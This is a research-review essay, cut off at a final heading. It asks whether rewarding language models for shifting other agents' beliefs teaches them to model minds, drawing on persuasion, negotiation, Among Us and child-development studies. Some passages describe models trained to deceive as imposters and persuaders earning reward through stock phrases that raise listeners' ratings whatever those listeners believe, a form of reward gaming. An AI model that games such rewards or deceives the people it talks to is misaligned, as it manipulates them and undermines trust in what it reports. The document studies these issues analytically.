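# Rewards for changing other agents' beliefs, and whether they teach AI systems to model minds

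## What is a reward over another agent's beliefs, and what is mentalizing?

Researchers train some language models with a reward that depends on what another agent comes to believe. Suppose a model has to argue that a town should close its main street to cars. Before the model writes, the listener, usually a second language model, rates its agreement with the proposal at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model argues that shops benefit from people on foot, and the listener replies and now rates its agreement at 0.55. The model receives a reward of 0.15, the increase in agreement, and training makes similar arguments more likely.

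To earn such rewards from many listeners, a model would benefit from working out what each one already thinks, such as that one worries about deliveries and another about parking. Psychologists call this mentalizing, or having a theory of mind. It means inferring what others believe, want or intend, and using those inferences to predict their behavior or decide how to act. But a model could also earn the rewards with a few phrases that raise most listeners' ratings, whatever those listeners think. Experiments on persuasion, negotiation, hidden-role games and teaching provide evidence on whether such training produces a general ability to model minds or habits that work only on the training partners.

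### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The system has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions given everything it has seen so far. For a language model, the actions are words and the policy is the model itself. A reward is a number that follows an action or a series of actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that when other agents are present, the best policy depends on theirs. For example, an argument that persuades one listener may annoy another. A model's training partner is the listener, opponent, student or judge it interacts with during training. Researchers often keep this partner "frozen", which means it does not learn during the training.

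A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and later used for the reasoning models of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four arguments to the same listener shift its agreement by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, the mean is 0.05 and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first argument more probable and the last one less probable. Several of the experiments below use an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect and compares each answer's reward with that estimate.

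Each answer's advantage comes from comparing it with the others in its group, so when all the sampled answers succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. In a hard game, a reward of "win" or "lose" will often produce such groups, but a reward for graded changes in belief seldom will, since four different arguments rarely move a listener by exactly the same amount.

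### Belief after minus belief before

The general form of the reward in the opening example is:

reward = belief after the message − belief before the message

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied this idea almost literally in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their models play a text version of the video game *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them one by one. Between messages in the discussion, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote to eject and adds up the probabilities they give to the true imposter. If a message lifts three crewmates from 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, the sum rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the speaker earns 0.15. Imposters get the same reward with the sign reversed, so they gain when the sum falls.

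*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the change in a listener's belief, although rewarding the level would be simpler, because a reward for the level would credit the persuader for receptiveness it did not create. If the listener started at 0.90, the persuader would receive 0.90 even for a remark about the weather. Over a conversation of any length, the changes also sum to the final belief minus the first one, so a model gains nothing by talking longer, or by annoying the listener and then winning it back.

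### Where the measurement comes from

Trainers cannot observe beliefs directly, so the experiments use different proxies for them, which can be ranked.

Some researchers measure the belief from inside the listener. Liu and colleagues ask a frozen listener model yes/no questions and record how much probability it gives to "yes" and to "no" as its next word. They do this in a copy of the conversation that they then discard, so the persuader never sees the questions. This gives a precise measure after every turn, but it requires access to the listener's internal probabilities, which rules out human listeners, and it assumes that these probabilities amount to a belief. One of Liu and colleagues' three questions asks whether the persuader is persuasive, which is closer to a judgment of the speaker than to a belief about the matter in dispute.

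At the next level down, the listener reports its own attitude. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) have the listener rate its agreement with a claim on a five-point scale before and after each turn. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han et al. ask about both and combine the answers. This would also work with people, although what a listener says in a rating may differ from what it would do.

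Further down, the reward comes from behaviour, such as a vote, a deal or a student's answer on a test. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each negotiating agent receives a single reward at the end. In one of the games, the buyer's reward is its share of the available gain. If the seller would accept as little as $60 and the buyer would pay as much as $100, a price of $70 gives the buyer $30 of the $40 gain, for a reward of 0.75. The calculation does not include the seller's beliefs. The seller may have conceded because the buyer judged its position correctly, or because this simulated seller concedes to anyone who asks three times.

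The most basic reward is for winning or losing, which is only loosely tied to anyone's beliefs. In the hidden-role games of *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a player receives 1 if its side achieves its aim and 0 if not. As Sarkar and colleagues observe, a player can identify the imposter correctly and still lose, or vote for the wrong player and win because the others voted well.

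Rewards on the two upper rungs are belief-based rewards, which the trainer computes from another agent's measured belief or from the change in it. Rewards for a deal, an acceptance or a win are outcome rewards, which depend only on how the interaction ends. The boundary is somewhat blurred, because a vote during a game can be both a measure of belief and a result. Rewards on the lower rungs measure outcomes that a system's users care about, and a listener's odd rating habits cannot inflate them. But each step down adds ways to earn the reward that don't depend on what the other agent thinks.

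Unlike all of these, an inference reward is given for correctly stating a hidden fact about another agent, such as its role or its belief. Zhang and colleagues also trained models this way, showing them part of a game's transcript and rewarding them for naming each player's secret team. The other players never see the answer, so it cannot influence them. Such a reward trains social reading, which is inferring others' hidden roles, beliefs or next actions from what they say and do. Belief-based rewards train social influence, which is changing others' beliefs or decisions through communication. (Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates also practise naming the imposter, but they learn directly from the correct answer through supervised training, not from a reward.) An inference reward therefore trains part of mentalizing directly, while a belief-based reward is given for a result that mentalizing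 might help to bring about.

### The false-belief test

Mentalizing is hard to test because people mostly believe what is true. Someone who ignores other minds and simply describes the world will predict others correctly most of the time. Psychologists therefore use a story about a person who holds a false belief. Wimmer and Perner built such a test as a puppet play, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it into the famous Sally-Anne test.

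*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a version in which Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Children are asked where Murat will look when he comes back for his chocolate. The correct answer is the drawer, because he does not know that Ayla moved it. Most three-year-olds answer "the toy box", where the chocolate really is. Children start to answer correctly at around four.

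Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the depth of this nesting is called the order of belief. "Where is the chocolate?" is a zero-order question because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes. "Where will Murat look?" is first-order because the answer depends on what Murat believes. "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" is second-order. Suppose Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but she doesn't notice him. Ayla will expect him to look in the drawer, because she falsely believes that he thinks the chocolate is still there. Children learn to answer second-order questions one to three years after first-order ones. Adults use second-order reasoning whenever they bargain, for instance when a buyer pretends to be indifferent so that the seller won't think the buyer is keen.

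The second-order question as it stands doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. A child who answers "the toy box" may be ignoring minds, or may be thinking of Murat's belief and forgetting Ayla's. Arslan and colleagues used a modified story in which the children's mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand. In this version, each order of reasoning leads to a different answer: the TV stand for zero order, the toy box for first, and the drawer for second. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% named the real location.

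Tests of mentalizing in machines need the same care. A shortcut is a surface rule that earns the reward or the right answer without tracking anyone's mental state. A test is informative about mentalizing only where the likely shortcuts and mentalizing give different answers.

### Reporting a belief and acting on it

A person who knows that Murat will look in the drawer can be expected to use that knowledge when hiding the chocolate from him. Language models do not always act on what they predict. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own actions to them "functional" theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly in 96.8% of cases, but it scored 0.97 points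 per round less than the best possible play. Choosing at random scores 1 point less than the best possible play, and a simple program that counted past moves scored 0.08 less.

Those models are old, but later ones show a similar gap. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on two-sentence stories, such as one in which a can of crisps contains mould and Mary carries the can to the cashier. GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time when asked whether a character knew about something like the mould. It was right 64.4% of the time when asked what the character would do next, such as pay or report the mould. When asked whether an action such as paying had been reasonable, it was right 40.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some models seem to have inferred what the character knew without using it in later answers. When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its answer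 to the first question, its score on the second rose from 67.0% to 96.9%.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved the comparison into a simulated household, where agents with different information have to complete tasks together. None of seven leading models completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, but they correctly answered 45.0% of questions about their partners' knowledge. These results somewhat exaggerate the gap, because completing a task three times out of three is a stricter standard than answering a question once, and the software that generated the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that strong models had already failed. On the standard tasks, Google's Gemini Pro did better at acting (39.2% of attempts) than at answering (27.5%). Since models can be better at either acting or answering, a score on one is weak evidence about the other.

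This gap is a reason to take belief-based and outcome rewards seriously as training signals. They score what a model does to another agent, so they might train the link between inference and action that question-answering leaves out. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of 16 models that handle images as well as text, found the same gap and left open whether reinforcement learning on outcomes could close it.

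But success in action is also ambiguous evidence of mentalizing. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses whatever beats the opponent's last move will defeat an opponent that only plays rock, without any idea of what the opponent thinks. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional theory of mind as adapting well, with or without an explicit model of the other agent. Finding out whether the skill is general requires testing which situations it still works in.

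### Three distances of transfer

Transfer is improvement on partners, games or kinds of task that played no part in training. It comes at three distances.

The smallest change from training is a new partner in the same task. Han and colleagues trained their persuaders against one listener model and tested them on listeners from other developers. A larger change is a new game of the same kind. Hua and colleagues trained a specialist model in each of six negotiation games and tested every specialist on all six, so a model that had learned to divide books, hats and balls also had to divide food, water and firewood. The largest change is a different kind of task, such as going from bargaining to false-belief stories, or from persuading a listener to teaching a student.

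A general capacity for mentalizing requires success with new partners, but such success is weak evidence of it, because a speaker who has found arguments that move nearly every listener needs no model of any one of them. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict the moves of unfamiliar simulated agents in small grid worlds. The paper distinguishes a general theory of mind, which is what the network learned about agents at large, from an agent-specific one, which is what it learned about a particular agent from a few observations. A persuader with only a general theory of mind would treat all listeners alike. A model would show evidence of an agent-specific one if it met two new listeners, learned that one feared the cost and the other the disruption, and persuaded them more effectively by arguing differently with each.

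Testing a model on a new game of the same kind rules out some learned habits but not others. For example, opening with a low offer works in most price negotiations, whoever the seller is. Bargaining and false-belief stories have much less in common on the surface, so a gain that carries over from one to the other is the strongest sign that training has improved how the model reasons about minds. This test still needs controls, because reinforcement learning can also make a model reason at greater length or follow formatting instructions more reliably. The gain should be larger than the gain from equal training on a reward that involves no other agent, and it should be larger on questions that require tracking a belief than on matched questions that do not.

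Gains that vanish with a new partner would be evidence against a general capacity, as would behaviour that stays the same when the experimenter changes only what the partner believes. Failure on the test farthest from training is weaker evidence by itself. Models often fail to act on beliefs they can report, so a model that bargains with a good sense of its counterpart might still answer a question about Murat's chocolate no better than before.

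## When does such a reward make it worth modelling other minds?

Belief-based rewards should teach mentalizing only if the best message depends on what the listener believes. The model cannot see those beliefs, so a model that infers them can choose better messages and earn more reward, and training strengthens whatever earns more. If the same message works best on everyone, inferring a particular listener's beliefs adds nothing to the reward.

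### Two kinds of listener

Suppose a persuader sends each listener one message, and listeners come in two equally common types. Sceptics want evidence, while independents dislike pressure and are more receptive to a proposal when told the choice is theirs. The persuader can cite facts, use this choice-framing, or make a generic argument that both types find fairly convincing. The table shows the reward, which is the change in agreement on the 0-to-1 scale.

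| Message | Sceptics | Independents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Choice-framing | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Generic argument | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

A persuader that cannot tell the types apart does best with the generic argument, which earns 0.20 per conversation. A persuader that always knows the type uses facts on sceptics and choice-framing on independents, and averages (0.30 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.275. Knowing the type is therefore worth 0.075. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information:

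value of information = average reward when choosing the best action for each belief − average reward of the best single action

The value of knowing the type cannot be negative, because the persuader can always ignore the type. It is zero whenever one action is at least as good as all the others for every belief that occurs.

Real persuaders have to guess the listener's type from clues, which is worth much less than knowing it. With a diagnosis that is right 80% of the time, the persuader averages 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25 with sceptics and 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18 with independents. The overall average is 0.215, only 0.015 better than the generic argument. At 75% accuracy the advantage disappears, and below that the persuader should ignore its diagnosis and use the generic argument. So a model that improves from 55% to 70% at identifying its listeners' types gets no extra reward,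 and this reward would not reinforce the improvement.

The threshold may be less of an obstacle for language models than for systems that learn from scratch, because language models have already learned much about people from text. GPT-5 was nearly always right about what the characters in SimpleToM's stories knew, so in easy cases it could start well above 75%. The reward would then mostly train the model to use an inference it could already make.

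The gain from knowing a listener's type also depends on the mix of listeners. If 90% are sceptics, always citing facts earns 0.26 and perfect knowledge earns 0.295, so the gain shrinks to 0.035. Acting on the 80% diagnosis every time would earn 0.243, less than always citing facts, because most of the listeners that the persuader took for independents would be sceptics. Using the generic argument on apparent independents and facts on everyone else would earn 0.266, barely better than facts alone. With only one type of listener, the best message is always the same and the gain is zero.

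A single frozen listener model comes close to that last case. It may start with different opinions on different topics, but it is likely to respond to the same styles of argument throughout. Adding listeners helps only if they call for different messages. A hundred simulated listeners with different names, jobs and opinions still amount to one type if the generic argument works best on all of them. This may be part of the reason models trained on persuasion rewards can become repetitive in their arguments. In this example, the value of knowing the type peaks at 0.0875 when three-quarters of listeners are sceptics, rather than when the mix is even, because facts and the generic argument then get the same reward and no single fixed message is best.

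### Asking questions and assigning credit

A persuader can also ask a question to learn the listener's type. Suppose the question reveals the type but uses up one message and leaves the listener's agreement unchanged, and that the effects of the other messages add up. In a three-message conversation, asking first leaves room for two tailored arguments, which earn 2 × 0.275 = 0.55, less than the 0.60 from three generic arguments. With four messages, asking first earns slightly more than using only generic arguments, 0.825 against 0.80. Asking first is therefore better only in longer conversations.

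Training also has to connect the later gains with the question. If the trainer credits each message only with the change in belief that immediately follows it, the question gets zero while a generic argument gets 0.20, so the model learns to stop asking. If the trainer credits every message with the total for the conversation, irrelevant remarks get as much credit as the question, and the model needs many conversations to tell them apart. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is worst in long games with one reward at the end, although a few roles avoid it, such as the Assassin in the hidden-role game Avalon, whose reward can depend on one inference about who another player is.

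Training can also fail to teach a model which message suits which listener if the model can't tell the listeners apart. Suppose a model tries each of the three messages once on a sceptic and once on an independent, and training compares each reward with the mean for that listener, as GRPO does before it divides by the standard deviation. Facts score 0.117 above the mean with the sceptic and 0.217 below it with the independent. If the model can't distinguish the two listeners, these results add up to −0.10 for facts. The sum is 0 for choice-framing and +0.10 for the generic argument, so training strengthens the generic argument. Once the model uses that argument nearly every time, it seldom tries the others and gets little further evidence that they sometimes work better. A model that can distinguish the listeners can learn to use facts with the sceptic and choice-framing with the independent.

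One remedy is to reward agents directly for predicting what others believe. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a small two-dimensional world with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but no agent knows at first which one. Team members can observe a combined measure of their distances from the target, while an adversary has to infer the target from their movements. The team's average reward was 1.89 with ordinary training, 2.21 when its members also learned to state their own beliefs, and 2.76 when they earned a further reward for predicting other agents' beliefs. These are preliminary results from one simple environment, with five training runs per condition. By design, agents could also earn the extra reward by steering towards situations in which others' beliefs were easy to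 predict.

Even when knowing about the listener increases the reward, the model needs only a clue that goes with the best message. The rule "If the listener mentions numbers, cite facts" would earn the full 0.275 if all sceptics mentioned numbers and no independents did. Such rules become unwieldy as listeners vary in more ways. Five separate yes-or-no beliefs make 32 kinds of listener. A model that estimated each belief and worked out a suitable message from them could handle combinations it had not seen in training, which a memorised list of rules could not do. Variety in partners is therefore most useful when training includes many combinations of beliefs and the test uses others.

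### Planning over other agents' beliefs

Researchers in automated planning have defined what it means to do all this optimally. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single agent acts in a world whose state it cannot see directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects over time. An optimal agent asks a question whenever it expects the answer to increase its later reward by more than asking reduces it, so it needs no special reward for asking.

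Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to worlds that contain other agents. In their interactive POMDP, the hidden state includes the other agents' beliefs, preferences and abilities as well as the physical facts. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the states that agent i considers at level l, when it faces one other agent j, as

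IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1)

where S is the set of physical states and M(j, l − 1) is the set of possible models of agent j, one level less deep. At level 0 the agent considers only the physical world. At level 1 a persuader considers what the listener believes about closing the main street, and at level 2 it also considers what the listener believes about the persuader, such as whether this is a sales pitch. After each exchange, the agent has to estimate what the other one observed and how that changed the other's beliefs, and then revise its own.

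The formalism also allows "subintentional" models of the other agent, which contain no beliefs. Such a model might be a simple machine that maps inputs to responses, or the assumption that the agent will keep choosing its moves in the same proportions as before. If a frozen listener behaves like such a machine, a planner could act optimally without modelling its mind.

Planning in this way also takes a lot of memory and computation. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) notes that both grow exponentially with the number of agents, and that one of the better approximate methods could handle five agents when the problem had no special structure to exploit. Deeper nesting of beliefs increases the computation too. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Moreno, Hughes and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate nested beliefs by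 sampling what other agents might believe. The computation their method needs grows as (nK)^l, for n players, K samples at each level and order of belief l. With two players and ten samples, that is 20 at first order, 400 at second and 8,000 at third.

One of Moreno and colleagues' games shows what such a model has to represent. A first player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize, and can listen for a growl before opening one. A second player hears whether the tiger growls but not from where, and earns a reward for predicting whether the first player will open a door or go on listening. After a growl, the second player doesn't know which door the first player thinks is dangerous, but can predict that the first player will open one because the first player is now certain. A model that records only the most likely content of the first player's belief leaves out this certainty.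 However, the second player can also earn the full reward against a sensible first player by always predicting opening after a growl and listening after silence, without representing certainty or anything else in the first player's mind.

If each further order takes more resources, it matters how much each one improves performance. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated agents playing four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors. Zero-order agents predicted an opponent's moves from its past behaviour. First-order agents predicted what the opponent would do if it were a zero-order agent, and second-order agents assumed that the opponent was reasoning like a first-order agent. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents of lower order, but a third order added little. Moreno and colleagues likewise expected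 strongly diminishing returns from higher orders, although their agents with higher-order belief models outperformed those with lower-order ones.

How useful each order is also depends on the partner. Modelling what a listener thinks of the persuader's motives is useless if the listener never considers those motives, which may be the case with a simple frozen model. Self-play could change this, because as partners get better at modelling others, the learner has more to model.

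Whether it is worth modelling other minds also depends on the game. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma with Incremental Rewards*, modelled a population in which strategies that use theory of mind compete with strategies that do not. The theory-of-mind strategies came to dominate, provided that agents were imperfectly rational and future gains were uncertain. If everyone reasoned perfectly and knew all the payoffs, a player could work out the others' moves from the rules, without learning about any particular player.

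### What a general agent must encode

These arguments concern what an agent would benefit from learning. Some theorists have instead tried to prove what a capable agent must have learned, however it was trained. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem proves much less than this slogan suggests, and they prove a result of their own.

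They consider a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives goals such as "reach state A and then state B, or else reach state C". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can estimate the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

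√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models of their world.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of opening a door, and the agent must choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times in 20 attempts, or it opens more than k times. A good agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 5 and "at most k" from 6 onwards, because "at most k" becomes more likely at 6. An observer who sees the choice switch at 6 can estimate the chance as 6/20, or 30%, even if the agent never represented this number explicitly. Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and found that it recovered fairly accurate models even when the agents failed completely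 at some goals.

The theorem doesn't show that a good persuader must contain a model of its listeners' minds, because it covers agents that can pursue many different goals, and a persuader may have only one, to raise agreement. The proof requires only a small set of goals, but that set includes bets like those about the door. A persuader that could make a listener agree to exactly three of ten requests, or to more than six, as instructed, would be much closer to the theorem's agent than one that could only increase agreement.

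The time horizon of the reward also matters. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent's choices can't be used to infer anything definite about any transition probability, even if it always acts optimally, because it only needs to know which action is best. Similarly, a model whose reward covers a single message has to rank facts above choice-framing for a given listener, but it doesn't have to know that facts will raise agreement by 0.30.

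The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, which excludes cases where other agents' beliefs are hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and allowed agents to choose at random. But the extended result holds only if the goals refer to the true state. Cifuentes notes that if they refer to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. In practice, most rewards for persuasion depend on something the agent can observe, such as a rating, a vote or a probability of saying "yes". A persuader could model how messages affect ratings without representing the beliefs behind them.

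*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes nearest to the persuader's situation because its theorems are about memory. They apply to agents that bet on future observations and do well on average. If two histories imply different odds for a future event, such an agent must distinguish them in its memory, except where the event is close to a coin-flip and a wrong bet barely affects performance. A persuader's history is the conversation so far. If one listener has mentioned delivery vans and another has complained about being lectured, and this affects how they will respond, a good enough persuader must remember the difference. The result covers only events the agent has to bet on, and a persuader could satisfy it by remembering the remarks without inferring anything about the people who made them.

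All of these theorems concern what an agent's choices or memory encode. Richens and colleagues point out that theirs does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For a persuader, a new listener is a new environment, so persuading many different listeners could require more knowledge than following many different instructions with the same listener.

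### Social life and the evolution of intelligence

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made a similar claim about humans and other primates, arguing that their intelligence evolved largely for dealing with one another. Byrne and Whiten called this idea Machiavellian intelligence in a 1988 book. On this view, animals that could anticipate, deceive and form alliances with their companions had more offspring, and the demands kept rising because their companions were also becoming cleverer, as opponents do in self-play. The best-known evidence comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

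The evidence for the theory is weaker than you might expect from its fame. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) based its conclusion on a comparison of more than 140 primate species. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) modelled the energy a large brain uses and the benefits it brings. The mix of challenges that best reproduced human brain size was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which the word "Machiavellian" suggests, seemed unimportant. Brain size is in any case a crude measure of mentalizing.

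Richens and colleagues raise a theoretical objection. Their proof uses simple either-or tasks for a lone agent, and they suggest that the need to succeed at such tasks without repeated attempts could have produced world models, and the abilities these support, without special social pressure. This is speculative, and an agent could model physical processes, such as how fruit ripens, without modelling what a rival knows. But it weakens the case for inferring social causes from general intelligence. Evolution is also a distant analogy for training on rewards, since it acted over millions of years on animals that had to find food and avoid predators as well as outwit each other.

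### Teaching children to deceive

Experiments with children are closer to the question, because they can test whether practice at changing someone's beliefs improves mentalizing within days. In *Learning to deceive has cognitive benefits* (2018), Ding, Heyman and colleagues recruited 42 children in China, about 40 months old on average, who showed no ability to deceive. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* describes a game in which each child hid a treat, such as popcorn, in one hand, and an adult had to choose the hand the child indicated. The child kept the treat if that hand was empty. The researchers randomly assigned the children to two groups that both played on four consecutive days, but taught only one group how to deceive the adult. Only the taught children improved significantly on tests of theory of mind and executive function, which includes self-control.

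The control group played the same game for the same prizes, which strengthens the design but makes the result weaker support for belief-based rewards. These untaught children could have won by pointing to the empty hand, yet four days of that incentive didn't measurably improve their mentalizing. The teaching made the difference, perhaps together with the success it brought. In machine learning terms, the experiment resembles supervised training followed by practice more than learning from reward alone.

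The game also hardly rewards mentalizing, by the logic of the two listener types. The adult always follows the child's hint, so the child always wins by pointing to the empty hand and gains nothing from knowing what this particular adult thinks. If the children's mentalizing did improve, it was probably because they heard explanations about misleading someone or because they gained self-control. Self-control also helps with false-belief tests, because a child has to hold back the answer "where it really is". *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) supports the first possibility. Three-year-olds in that study improved at false-belief questions after conversations about objects that looked like something else, but not after handling such objects without the conversation.

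The size of the benefit is also in doubt. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) note in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* that the final test came only a day after the last lesson, and that the gain may have been a short-lived effect of practice in taking another's perspective.

A separate experiment did test reward without instruction. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018) had children who were nearly three play ten rounds a day of a game they could win only by deceiving. Most discovered deception by the tenth day, and those who had started with better mentalizing and self-control discovered it sooner. So reward alone was enough to teach deception, and mentalizing helped children discover it. But learning to deceive may not have improved their mentalizing, since a child may have learned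 only to point to the wrong place.

There is better evidence for the opposite direction, that modelling minds leads to deception. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, taught one group of three-year-olds about mental states and a control group about physical concepts. All 42 children had previously been honest in ten out of ten rounds of a hiding game, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. After the training, the children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently and lied significantly more than the controls, a difference that lasted for over a month. The control children also lied more as they kept playing, so part of the increase came from experience of the game.

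This is impressive transfer, from answering questions about beliefs to exploiting a false belief for gain. *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996) found more modest transfer, from practised concepts to an unpractised one. Two weeks of practice with feedback on questions about desire and perception improved three-year-olds' answers about false beliefs, compared with a control group that practised reasoning about number. The children's practice on desire and perception resembles training with an inference reward.

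The effects do not always last. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had all told the truth about a disappointing present at the start. One group had four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion and bluffing, while a control group read about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the trained children were more likely to tell a polite lie about a disappointing present, but after six months the groups no longer differed. Each group had a different teacher, so differences between the teachers could account for some of the effect.

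Studies that follow children without training them also give little support to the idea that lying builds mentalizing. Wang and colleagues tested 104 preschoolers three times at four-month intervals. Understanding false beliefs predicted later lying, but lying did not predict later understanding of false beliefs. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, 2021) followed 97 slightly younger children on a similar schedule. False-belief understanding did not predict lying in this group, but simpler insights did, such as knowing that people want different things. The only link they found from lying to later mentalizing was negative. Children who lied more were later worse at understanding how a false belief affects someone's feelings.

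A fairer test of whether practice builds mentalizing would use a task in which the right action depends on the other person's belief. Bass, Gopnik and colleagues used a teaching task of this kind in *Children's developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection*. Red blocks made a toy light up, but some learners wrongly thought that square blocks did, and others thought that round ones did. A child had to point out a red circle to correct the first mistake and a red square to correct the second. Four-year-olds reliably chose the evidence that contradicted their learner's mistake, but three-year-olds did not. In a later experiment with a new task, the researchers trained children for six weeks to choose evidence for a learner and found tentative signs that the children's mentalizing improved.

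## Do agents trained from scratch come to represent what others know?

When a language model persuades its listeners well, it is hard to tell whether it learned to model minds from its rewards or had already learned to do so from human text. Small agents that start from random settings and learn only by trial and error avoid this problem. If such an agent comes to track what another agent knows, it must have learned to do so in training. Many experiments with such agents date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still use some of the same games to test newer systems.

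### Acting on what another agent can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapts work with chimpanzees into a game on a small grid. In the chimpanzee work, a low-ranking animal and a dominant one faced each other with food between them, and the low-ranking one got more food when its rival couldn't see some of it. In the game, the learning agent gains 1,000 points for reaching food that a dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for reaching food the dominant agent can see. It also loses 0.1 points for every step. To choose well, the learning agent has to combine the dominant agent's position, the direction it faces and the food's position.

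After 20 million steps of training, the best type of agent took the food in 93.4% of cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of cases where it wasn't. No one had told the agents what the dominant agent could see, so reward was enough to teach them this task. But agents learned it well only when what they saw and how they moved were both based on their own viewpoint rather than a fixed map.

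Yet the fixed map was the better format for judging whether the dominant agent could see the food. When Labash and colleagues trained networks on that question alone, using the correct answers, those given the map exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those given the agent's viewpoint had reached only about 83% after twenty. The map made the inference easier but was a poor format for learning to act on it, which resembles the gap between answering and acting in language models.

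The experiment provides little evidence of transfer, because Labash and colleagues trained and tested the agents on the same task. They call the result "level 0" perspective taking, since children and chimpanzees solve such problems without thousands of practice rounds. The agents could also succeed with the simple rule "take the food if it is behind the other agent", which always works because nothing blocks the dominant agent's view of what is in front of it. A harder test would let the dominant agent see the food and then turn away. It would then know about food it could no longer see, and the rule would fail if the reward depended on what it knew.

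### Belief models that the designers supplied

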